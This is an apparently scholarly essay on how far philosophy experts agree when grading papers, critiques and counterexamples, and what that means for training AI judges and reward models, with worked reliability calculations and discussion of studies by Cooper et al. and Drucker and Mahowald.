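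Philosophy journals are also highly selective. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), David Wallace calculated that a top journal had accepted 10 of the 510 papers it received in 2022. Editors reject many papers without consulting a referee (desk rejection). Ergo's editors send a paper to referees only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of acceptance.

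A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the variance in quality across all submissions equals the variance of referees' errors, so that one referee's rating has a reliability of 0.50. Suppose also that quality follows a normal distribution and that editors send out exactly the best fifth. The variance in quality among those papers is about 22% of the variance across all submissions, so the reliability falls to 0.22 / 1.22, or about 0.18, even though the referees are just as careful. Real editors make mistakes, so the papers they send out vary more in quality and the fall is smaller.

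Which agreement figure a developer needs depends on what the judge will compare. If it must tell a publishable paper from a weak undergraduate essay, 0.18 is far too low. But reinforcement learning usually compares several essays by one model on one question, and these may be close in quality. If they are, the labels have to support fine distinctions, and the low figure is more relevant.

Editors can also lower agreement by choosing referees who will notice different things. A paper on what brain experiments show about free will might go to a metaphysician and to someone who knows the experiments. In a hypothetical set of 100 such papers, 20 contain a philosophical mistake that only the metaphysician notices, another 20 misreport the experiments in a way that only the other referee notices, and the remaining 60 are fine. If each referee rejects only the 20 papers they see a problem with,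 together they catch every mistake. But they agree on only 60 of the 100 papers, when chance alone would have them agree on 68, so kappa is −0.25.

If a developer averaged these verdicts, the 40 flawed papers would all get borderline scores. A better rule for this pair is to fail any paper that either referee rejects. One referee's "accept" would be a weak label for overall quality, since it only means that the paper has no flaw that this referee could recognise.

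### Whether referees find real mistakes

K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, defends peer review on similar grounds in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat* (2025). Wray argues that critics have put too much weight on agreement between referees. In Wray's view, peer review is effective at finding mistakes, so low agreement isn't damning.

The free-will example shows that this is possible when referees have different expertise. A toy model from the philosophy of mathematics shows that it is also possible when they have the same expertise. Referees at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science had shown higher kappas than referees in clinical neuroscience and information science. Some philosophers wondered whether this was evidence that mathematical standards are unusually objective, and the model was a response to that suggestion.

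In the model, a paper is either fatally flawed or sound. A referee who detects a flaw always recommends rejection. Otherwise the recommendation depends on taste, which covers whether the referee finds the result interesting, important enough for the journal, and so on. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are flawed and that both referees detect every flaw. Each then recommends half of the 80 sound papers, independently of the other. They agree on the 20 flawed papers and, on average, on 40 of the sound ones, which makes 60. Each accepts 40 papers in total, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.52, and

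kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

That matches the average that Bornmann and colleagues found, even though these imaginary referees never miss a fatal flaw.

Two referees who never detect flaws but have similar tastes might each recommend 50 of the 100 papers and agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.50, so their kappa is 0.60. They look far more dependable than the first pair, although flaws have no effect on their recommendations. If their tastes overlapped only slightly, so that they agreed on 58 papers, their kappa would be 0.16, almost the same as that of the perfect flaw-finders.

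So a high kappa in mathematics might come from shared taste, and a low kappa in philosophy doesn't show that philosophers lack objective standards. The model simplifies a lot, since real referees report flaws that aren't there and many real flaws are fixable. But even in this simple case, we can't tell from kappa which explanation is right, and I don't see how adding the complications would help.

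This answers the usual objection to Wray's view but doesn't support the view. A kappa of 0.17 is consistent with referees finding every mistake and with their finding none. We need separate evidence that the mistakes referees report are real before we can claim that peer review finds mistakes.

One way to get it would be to show each objection in a referee's report to the paper's other referee and ask whether it holds. Something like this happened with the Descartes essay, where the graders went on to argue about the penalty once they had seen the paraphrased passages. Referees would probably also agree about a misquotation or an invalid step in a philosophy paper. They might not agree that the author "ignores an obvious reply", since the second referee may think the reply is hopeless. If most of the reasons for rejection are complaints of that sort, as Chappell's remark suggests they could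 be, Wray's defence is weaker for philosophy than for fields where more of the mistakes can be checked.

For training a judge, the objections in a report are therefore more useful than the verdict. An objection that the other referee accepts on reflection is a decent label for a specific fault, even if only one of them found it. The verdict also reflects the referee's taste and severity, and the journal's decision reflects the editors' judgement as well. Rob Rupert, an editor of the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, explains in *How to Read Rejection* that referees advise and editors decide. The editors may reject a paper that its referees liked, or bring in another referee when the reports are mixed. A data set of accepted and rejected papers would record those choices as if they were facts about the papers.

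### Which standards referees share

Referees may also share tastes because of past editorial policy. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, examine changes of editorial policy at the British journal *Mind* under G. E. Moore and then Gilbert Ryle, two leading figures in analytic philosophy. They argue that peer review there was partisan, favouring some approaches over others. They also think that philosophy has no established, reliable method, so an editor who claimed that the favoured approach produced better work would have no neutral way to show it. *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, published in Daily Nous, extends this argument to current practice and proposes that journals relax their standards and let a wider range of people decide what gets in.

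Two episodes at one journal, both many decades old, are weak evidence about how referees behave today. But Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove that, under minimal assumptions, even impartial editorial procedures put less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage.

A calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose that submissions average 50 out of 100 in quality and that the journal wants papers of at least 65. Two papers each get a rating of 75. The first belongs to a well-known programme with plenty of expert referees, whose ratings have a reliability of 0.75. The editor's best estimate of its quality is 50 + 0.75 × 25, or about 69, so the editor accepts it. The second belongs to a programme that few referees know well, so its rating has a reliability of only 0.50. The best estimate of its quality is 62.5, so the editor rejects it.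 The editor applied the same sensible rule to both papers, but will accept strong papers from the less familiar programme less often.

If Katzav and Vaesen are right, high agreement between referees can be a warning sign. Suppose that the verdicts of two referees from the same school of philosophy correlate at 0.6, and those of two from different schools at 0.1. A journal that draws its referees equally and at random from two schools will have an average correlation of about 0.35. If it stops using one school, the average rises to 0.6, and by the usual measure its refereeing has improved greatly. A developer who chose the journal with the most consistent verdicts might therefore choose the narrowest one. The judge would then learn that school's preferences, and testing it on more verdicts from the same journal wouldn't reveal the problem, because those verdicts would contain the same error.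 The developer would need to recruit referees from several schools, record each referee's school, and report agreement within and between schools separately.

Some developers may be content with one school's standard. That's defensible if they describe the reward as measuring quality by the standards of, say, current analytic philosophy.

Neil Levy questions whether a paper's quality lies entirely in its text, as both the critics and the defenders tend to assume. Levy argues that quality depends partly on the attitudes of authors, referees and readers, and that these attitudes should affect how we assess a text. A reader who trusts that a difficult passage makes sense will work to understand it, and may find something good that an impatient reader would miss.

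Habgood-Coote, reviewing Levy for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, compares a sentence from the analytic literature, "Could the grounds's grounding the grounded ground the grounded?", with an equally forbidding French sentence about "the trace" by Jacques Derrida. In English-language philosophy, the label "analytic" has come to serve as a guarantee of intellectual quality. Readers who accept that guarantee have a reason to be patient with the analytic sentence but not Derrida's, before they have understood either.

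Critics of journals often cite evidence that published papers do poorly when resubmitted with cosmetic changes, and that journals repeatedly rejected some papers that later became classics. Levy accepts that this makes publication somewhat arbitrary but denies that it shows journals are bad at selecting excellent papers. Selection can be both arbitrary and good if there are more excellent papers than places. If 50 excellent papers compete for 10 places and the journal picks among them at random, everything it publishes is excellent, but so are the 40 papers it rejects, which makes "rejected" a very poor label for their quality. A second round would on average choose only two of the same ten.

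If quality depends on context, a referee's verdict applies to a text as read in a particular setting, and a judge that sees only the text can't recover what the setting contributed. Ergo hides authors' names from its area editors and referees, but the referees still know which journal they are reading for and can often recognise a school from its vocabulary. A developer could tell every referee the same things about a text's origin and purpose, and give the judge that information too. It would also be worth showing the same papers to different referees with different descriptions of their origin. If the verdicts changed with the description, Levy could say the referees were responding properly to context, while someone who locates quality in the text would call it bias. The developer would have to decide which view the reward should follow.

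## How far experts agree about single critiques and counterexamples

A referee's verdict covers a whole paper, so two referees can differ because they care about different parts of it. Experts should find it easier to agree about something smaller, such as one objection to one argument. Two studies have tested this on philosophical material, with quite different results. In one, experts used a long rubric and discussed their differences, and their judgements ended up close together. In the other, experts separately judged counterexamples to definitions and agreed only a little better than journal referees do.

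### Grading one objection at a time

The dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which includes the mock proof about Aunt Dahlia, pairs positions with critiques that try to refute them. The 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other fields. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six experts contributed 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated 946 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld 211, and the other four between 25 and 130 each. According to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, one rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

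The graders give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
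| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's overall score depends mostly on its centrality and strength. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower that by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves a reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. The grader starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score.

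The rubric also settles many questions that graders could otherwise disagree about. A critique such as "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of 0 unless it comes with an argument. If a position is ambiguous, graders should mainly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. These rules probably raise agreement, but some of them could have been different. A rubric that favoured the critique in ambiguous cases might produce as much agreement, but on different scores.

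One position in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they approve of, partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. A critique imagines a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would express her views best. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. Four graders rated this critique:

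| Grader | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The graders' strength scores differ by as much as 0.39, but their overall scores lie within 0.08 of each other. Many critiques can be read either as a weak attack on something important or as a strong attack on something minor, and both readings give about the same product of strength and centrality. Cooper and colleagues therefore never compare strength or centrality separately. A developer who trained a judge on the separate scores would be teaching it differences in how graders divide their assessment between strength and centrality, even where they agree on the overall score.

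### Turning seven scores into one distance

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a custom loss, which is a weighted average of the gaps between them:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings on that item. If the reference grader gives the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss uses only the overall and clarity differences, weighted equally, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably say how strong it is. Ratings that differ by 0.14 on every item have a loss of 0.14.

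A critique about freedom shows what a large loss looks like. The position it attacks is that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live with the same constraint for practically their whole lives, so it seems odd to call one of them free to walk around and the other unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, 0.30 for strength and 0.34 for correctness. Oesterheld gave it 0.78, 0.83 and 0.95. They also differed by 0.14 on clarity and agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1, so

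loss = 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.61 ≈ 0.40

Two other graders, Alexander Kastner and Chi Nguyen, differed on this critique only by 0.02 for correctness, which is a loss of 0.002.

Averaged over all the critiques they had in common, each grader's distance from Cooper's first ratings was much smaller than 0.40. It was also smaller than that of GPT-5, the best judge in the study:

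| Grader | Critiques shared with Cooper | Grader's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Oesterheld has the clearest lead over GPT-5. Kastner's lead is less certain because the error ranges (±0.023 for Kastner and ±0.033 for GPT-5) overlap.

It's hard to say whether a loss of 0.139 is good in itself. Most of the critiques are weak, with an average overall score a little above 0.3, and two graders who rate nearly everything low will have a small loss even if they can't tell the better critiques from the worse ones. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error, a related measure, than a grader who gave every critique the average score. They don't report the custom loss for such a grader, so we don't know how far 0.139 is from the loss of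 a grader with no skill.

### Correlations and newer judges

A later release uses correlation, which is easier to interpret. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded dataset, LMCA, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to the research group Epoch AI, a judge's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible judge would score about 85.

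If the best possible judge gives every critique its consensus score, its estimated correlation of 0.85 with the experts' averages is the square root of those averages' reliability. Their reliability is then roughly 0.85 squared, or 0.72, even though more than half of these "averages" are a single person's rating. Reliability was 0.31 for Diederich's readers, who graded by their own standards, and 0.34 for journal referees.

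Some of that advantage comes from the choice of critiques. The 2025 dataset mixes hopeless critiques with decisive ones, and this wide range of quality raises reliability, just as a journal's narrow range lowers it. The models' critiques are disproportionately weak, and the team's long ones are almost always strong. The graders didn't see where a critique came from, but they could often recognise a model's style. If they then expected the critique to be weak, some of their agreement would come from recognising the same source.

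In August 2026 the best judges still scored well below 85 on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that judges would start to reach the ceiling in about a year. Their combined index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and tests of consistency and decision theory 20% each. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated maximum of 91. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, it would have needed about 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, so its correlation with the experts was at least about 0.56.

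A judge's ability to rank critiques of the same position correctly matters more for reinforcement learning, which usually compares several answers to one question. The 2025 study measured this with an error rate that counts a mistake more heavily when the human ratings are further apart. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference: Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. The models are now more than a year old, so the result may no longer hold.

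### What discussion and double-checking changed

To see how much the graders could reduce their disagreement, the team picked 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four graders rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. The group then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were instructed to change a rating only because of a point about the position or critique, not just because others disagreed.

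Before the discussion, the graders' mean distances from the final average, measured by the custom loss, ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's distance was 0.169, so every grader was closer to the final average than GPT-5 was, even before the discussion.

The comparison favours the graders over GPT-5, because the average includes their ratings but not GPT-5's. Suppose three graders give a critique 0.5 and a fourth gives it 0.9. The fourth is 0.4 away from the others but only 0.3 away from the average of all four, which is 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the graders' final distances by between a fifth and a third, depending on how many people rated the critique, to roughly 0.07 to 0.09. That is still only about half of GPT-5's distance.

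Conformity is harder to rule out. People who spend eight hours together may give way to whoever is most confident or most tired of arguing, and may sincerely believe that the arguments persuaded them. The more reliable of Szafran's two panels may have reached agreement in a similar way. To test this, someone could ask experts who weren't at the meetings to rate the same 52 critiques. If discussion brought the graders closer to the consensus score, their revised ratings should match the new experts' average better than their first ratings did. This test is still possible because the dataset includes the ratings from before and after discussion.

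Cooper's double-checking is some evidence that the improvement wasn't all conformity. She rechecked nearly all of her ratings before the discussion and before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. That drop was at least 70% of the total reduction by the end of the meetings. She could also consult the best judges' ratings, but felt that they helped very little compared with rechecking.

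Part of this fall is also an artefact, because the final average includes Cooper's new ratings, which pull it towards themselves. If her new ratings were no better than her old ones, just different, and the discussion then didn't change them, her distance from the average would still fall by about a fifth with this number of graders, to roughly 0.10. The actual fall was nearly twice as large, so she probably did get closer to the others' view. But she had rated many of these critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so some of the gain may come from applying the new version rather than from catching mistakes.

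Double-checking also took much less expert time than discussion. If all six graders attended both meetings, as the announcement suggests, discussion took up to 55 minutes of expert time per critique, on top of the original ratings.

### Why the graders disagreed

Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The graders couldn't agree whether the post's claim that such beliefs still matter was its main conclusion or only one of several. A critique of the post's opening assumption is much more damaging on some readings than on others.

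Vague critiques also cause disagreement, especially when a model wrote them. A critique may suggest an objection that the grader already knows to be good without actually stating it. Some graders will give it credit for that objection, while others will grade only what is written. Models also sometimes make a correct point and then show in the next few sentences that they haven't understood it. Expertise doesn't obviously help, and could make the disagreement worse, since experts know more good objections to read into a vague critique.

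Graders also have to decide how much the critique's audience already knows. One position holds that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique of this position relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Many people find that view intuitive, which makes the critique fairly strong at first sight. But philosophers have serious arguments against person-affecting views, and a grader who takes those into account will give a lower score. The team tried to balance the two approaches but didn't always agree on how.

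Graders often disagreed about correctness only because they had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and they could usually settle this quickly. For strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for a gap of less than 0.3. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually give a specific reason even for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

After discussion, the vast majority of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two graders. A gap of 0.3 is still wide if the ratings are used as rewards. On the rubric, 0.5 means a critique is a significant problem for the position and 0 means it is no real problem, so graders 0.3 apart can hold quite different opinions of it.

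Three disagreements stayed large. In one, graders continued to find each other's readings implausible. Another was about the critique with the missing legs, and depended on how compelling graders found the comparison. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, and the other three graders gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Since Cooper rated almost the whole dataset and most critiques have no other rating, a judge trained on the dataset mostly learns Cooper's reactions. It would learn to give this critique 0.35, although the average of the four graders is 0.63.

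The last critique was of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Under the rubric, graders should discount an objection that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it already and could accept it without changing their mind. The graders disagreed about how far that was true here, and their overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A supporter of forced relocation has surely heard of the right to choose one's home but may not have given it enough weight, and the rubric doesn't specify how much credit a critique should get for reminding someone of a familiar value.

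### Whether arguments are easier to rate than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built the dataset on the thesis that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, which is close to Pryor's claim about marking student papers. They think their results support the thesis. Most of the large disagreements shrank after discussion, and in one case graders with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed about how strong the critique was. Cooper and colleagues also point out that although philosophers have settled few of their big debates, both sides often agree on which arguments are important. But two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree completely about whether it works.

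The study doesn't test whether graders agree more about critiques than about conclusions, because nobody recorded how they rated the conclusions. The graders could also have estimated how likely each position was to be true, and the team could then have checked whether these estimates correlated less well between graders than the ratings of critiques did. Without those estimates, we can't tell whether the graders agree about arguments because arguments are easier to rate or because these six people agree about most things.

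The second explanation is a serious possibility, because several of the graders work together and share an interest in decision theory and AI safety. If they all find the same premises plausible, they will rarely disagree about a critique that depends on one of those premises. Journals that draw their referees from one school of philosophy raise the same worry. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other graders might have produced different results.

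Some critiques also can't be rated without taking a side on the conclusion. For example, a position may rest entirely on the claim that God exists, and the critique may deny it. The grader's score for strength then depends on whether they believe God exists. The thought experiment about missing legs is a milder case, because people's intuitions about it tend to match their views about freedom. The graders found that taking sides caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, which is the study's best evidence for the thesis. If this finding holds for philosophers with more varied views, a developer could remove much of the disagreement by choosing positions that state their conclusions and assumptions clearly.

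### Counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, when Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, Socrates asks about returning a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models test definitions this way. One copy of a model gave a counterexample to a definition, another copy revised the definition in response, and they repeated these steps. For each of 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and forgiving, the models started from a simple definition that Drucker, a philosopher, had written.

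Five graders judged 60 of the counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5. They were Drucker, the linguist Mahowald, and three philosophy graduate students. A counterexample was valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, and invalid if the definition already handled the case or the scenario was unclear. Opus 4.5 judged the same 60.

All five graders and Opus agreed about some counterexamples. One counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who plays without enjoying it. They all accepted it, because poker is still a game. Another definition required a "neighbour" to live in close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. They all rejected it, because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

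But agreement was low. Kappa averaged about 0.27 across the ten pairs of graders, ranging from 0.10 to 0.38. This is higher than the 0.17 for journal referees but much lower than one might expect for a few sentences about an everyday word. On average, two graders gave the same verdict on 68% of the counterexamples, when chance alone would produce about 56%.

The five graders disagreed about a counterexample to a short definition of "accuse" as "to say someone did something wrong". In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three graders accepted it. The fourth thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition correctly included this. The fifth said that the definition was ambiguous. It could mean saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, and this covers the case if leaving the milk out is wrong. Or it could mean saying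 both that someone did a thing and that the thing was wrong. The mother hasn't said that it was wrong, so on this reading the definition leaves out what looks like an accusation. The graders could all agree that she accused the child and still give different verdicts if they read the definition differently, just as graders of critiques disagreed because of how they had read a position.

Other disputes were about the concept itself. One counterexample to a repaired definition of "game" described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five graders rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. The fifth thought it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the counterexample and cited developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, an appeal to authority earns no credit, which seems right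 for an argument about dualism. But how people use the word "game" is evidence about what it means, and English speakers do talk about games of make-believe. The four-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence that Opus was wrong.

Cases like this may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although a loss and a kappa can't be compared directly. A counterexample usually depends on whether a word seems to fit an unusual case, and a grader who thinks it doesn't may have little more to say. Some of the graders' comments were as short as "classic!" and "seems totally fine". Critiques of arguments more often give graders reasons to examine. Drucker and Mahowald's graders also had no detailed rubric like the one for critiques, and the reported agreement is between their separate verdicts, with no attempt to settle differences. Discussion would probably have resolved the case of the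 milk, since one grader had already spotted the ambiguity, but it might not have helped with make-believe.

### A more lenient judge

The graders accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. Five graders and 60 counterexamples give 300 comparisons between a grader's verdict and Opus's. They disagreed in 108 of these, and in 96 of the 108 it was Opus that accepted the counterexample. The remaining numbers follow from the percentages:

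| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

A grader agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A developer could put some trust in its rejections, but would need another check on what it accepts. Opus had also written these counterexamples, which may be why it was lenient. The graders didn't judge any counterexamples by other models, so the study can't show whether Opus favours its own work or is lenient with counterexamples in general.

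Even so, Opus's mean kappa with the individual graders was about 0.33, slightly higher than the 0.27 between the graders themselves, although its raw agreement with them was lower, at 64% against 68%. This is because Opus accepted far more counterexamples than the graders did. It would agree with a grader by chance only about 46% of the time, against 56% for two graders, so its 64% is further above chance. Opus seems to be about as good as a grader at telling better counterexamples from worse ones, but it applies a lower standard for accepting them. The graders' importance scores for the counterexamples fit this reading. On average, they correlated at 0.42 with each other and at 0.44 with Opus's scores.

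With only 60 counterexamples, neither gap is large enough to show that Opus agrees with graders more than they agree with each other. Opus's kappa with the graders' majority verdict was higher, at 0.42, but the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.59. As with the judges of answers to cultural questions, the group's verdict is also easier to match than one person's opinion. Drucker and Mahowald don't report how well each grader matched the majority of the other four.

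Opus judged the rest of the game, and its leniency makes those results look better than they are. In games that Opus played against itself, it accepted 69% of the counterexamples to the original definitions but only 17% to 30% of those to definitions that had already been repaired five or more times. In longer games between three other models, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. The later definitions looked more and more like lists of special cases. Many of the repairs responded to counterexamples that Opus itself judged invalid, and the true number was even higher if the graders' stricter standard is right.

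## How to collect more reliable expert labels

When experts agree as little as they did about counterexamples, one expert's verdict is an unreliable label. Developers can collect more grades for each text or change how they collect them. Most of these methods take expert time, and none removes all of the disagreement.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging reduces everything that varies from one grader to the next, which includes severity, particular reactions and chance on the day. If the errors of k graders are independent, the error variance of their average is 1/k of a single grader's, while the variance between texts stays the same. The Spearman–Brown formula turns this into reliabilities. If one grader's marks have a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

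R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.3, slightly below the average for journal referees. Ten graders then have a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81, and nine fall just short of 0.8. If r is 0.5, four graders reach 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 would take 21 graders when r is 0.3 and nine when r is 0.5. If each grader spends half an hour on a text, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 saves three hours of grading per text at a target of 0.8, so it can be worth spending a good deal to improve individual grades.

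Having one grader mark the same text several times is a poor substitute for having several graders mark it. Averaging the repeated marks reduces random variation in that grader's judgement, but it doesn't remove consistent biases, such as severity or a dislike of thought experiments.

### Errors that graders share

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. If each grader's error has a variance of 1 and any two graders' errors have a correlation of c, the error variance of the average is

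c + (1 − c) / k

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten graders' scores has 28% of the error variance of a single grader's score, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Adding more graders can't reduce this below 20%, so the average of even a thousand is slightly less reliable than the average of five independent graders.

The usual reliability figures can't detect errors that graders share, because they include those errors in the variance between texts. Suppose that true quality and each grader's error both have a variance of 1, that quality is unrelated to error, and that the errors of any two graders correlate at 0.2. Two graders' marks then correlate at 1.2 / 2, or 0.6, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten graders a reliability of about 0.94. But true quality accounts for only 1 / 1.28, or 78%, of the variance in that average.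 A developer who looked only at the 0.94 would think the labels were much more accurate than they are.

### Jury theorems and philosophical traditions

*Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) gives the best-developed argument for using many graders in academia. It proposes that academics post their papers online for anyone to review, and argues that this would sort papers by quality better than the one to three referees a journal usually consults.

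The Condorcet jury theorem applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that the question has a correct answer, that the voters are right more than half the time on average, and that their votes are independent given the correct answer. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right. If each referee is right about 70% of papers, a majority of three is right about 78% and a majority of five about 84%. If voters are right less than half the time on average, larger groups are less likely to be right. When each referee is right about 40% of papers, a majority of three is right about 35% and a majority of five about 32%.

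A second theorem uses scores instead of votes. If each reviewer's score varies randomly around the paper's quality with variance σ², the average of n scores has variance σ²/n. The Spearman–Brown formula uses the same arithmetic. But "quality" here means the consensus score, so we need another reason to think the consensus is right.

The third theorem applies even when reviewers want different things. One might want more discussion of historical texts than the shared standard calls for, and another less. Arvan and colleagues assume that such biases average out to zero, so with enough reviewers they cancel. This is encouraging for philosophy, because graders needn't agree about every criterion. But their preferences must be spread evenly around the standard, and ten graders from a department that prizes formal rigour would all lean the same way, so their biases wouldn't cancel.

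Arvan and colleagues defend the assumptions about competence and a shared standard by arguing that peer review makes no sense without them. If researchers can't recognise good papers better than chance, or don't roughly agree on what makes a paper good, journals can't select for quality. This argument works well against someone who trusts journals, but a developer unsure whether to trust expert labels needs evidence that the assumptions are true, and Arvan and colleagues leave that question open.

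The independence assumption is harder to defend. They admit that correlated votes can, in the worst case, make a group do worse than its individual members. But they point out that academics like to contest each other's views, and that prediction markets, where traders can see what others think, forecast whether studies will replicate at least as well as private surveys do. They also expect genuine experts to be fairly independent, because an expert knows the field's methods for reaching true beliefs and doesn't just copy colleagues.

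This last reply doesn't fit well with their own earlier warning that specialists risk group-think because they attend the same conferences and share drafts. It is especially doubtful for philosophers trained in one tradition. Even if two of them have never met, they may make the same mistake because the method they both learned has a blind spot. Suppose that each such referee is right only 30% of the time about the fifth of papers that challenge something they were all taught, and 80% of the time about the rest. Each is then right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority verdict of a panel of thousands would almost never be wrong. But this panel's majority would be right about only 80% of papers, because it would misjudge nearly all of the challenging ones.

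Recruiting graders from more than one tradition helps more than recruiting more from the same one. If the errors in the earlier example correlate at 0.2 within a tradition but are independent across traditions, five graders from each of two traditions leave an error variance of 0.18, which is lower than even an unlimited number from one tradition could achieve. This assumes that both traditions are trying to measure the same quality. Arvan and colleagues also suggest publishing the experts' average score next to the average of all reviewers, since a gap between them could reveal group-think among specialists or mob behaviour among outsiders. Developers could likewise publish the average for each tradition.

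Graders also differ in reliability, and a plain average ignores this. Cohen's reliability estimates for trained admissions graders ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. Putting the marks of the graders at the two ends on a common scale and averaging them equally gives a reliability of about 0.65, which is worse than using the more reliable grader alone. Arvan and colleagues recommend weighting each grader by the inverse of their error variance when competence is known. In this example, that gives the more reliable grader 80% of the weight and raises the reliability to about 0.74. However, a grader with unusual but sound criteria may look erratic and lose influence.

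### Correcting for severity

Differences in graders' severity are the easiest part of the disagreement to remove. If graders mark the same texts, or are assigned texts at random, a developer can subtract each grader's average from that grader's marks. Dividing the results by the spread of the grader's marks also corrects for some graders using more of the scale than others. This takes no extra grading, but the developer has to record who graded what. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) notes that public benchmarks often leave this information out.

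The gain from removing differences in graders' severity depends on how large those differences are. In Brennan's invented figures they are very small, and removing them raises a single mark's reliability only from 0.72 to 0.74. At the general medical journal, differences between reviewers account for 23% of the variation, and removing them would raise the manuscripts' share from 17% to 22% (17 / 77). This is a larger gain, but most of the variation would still be unexplained.

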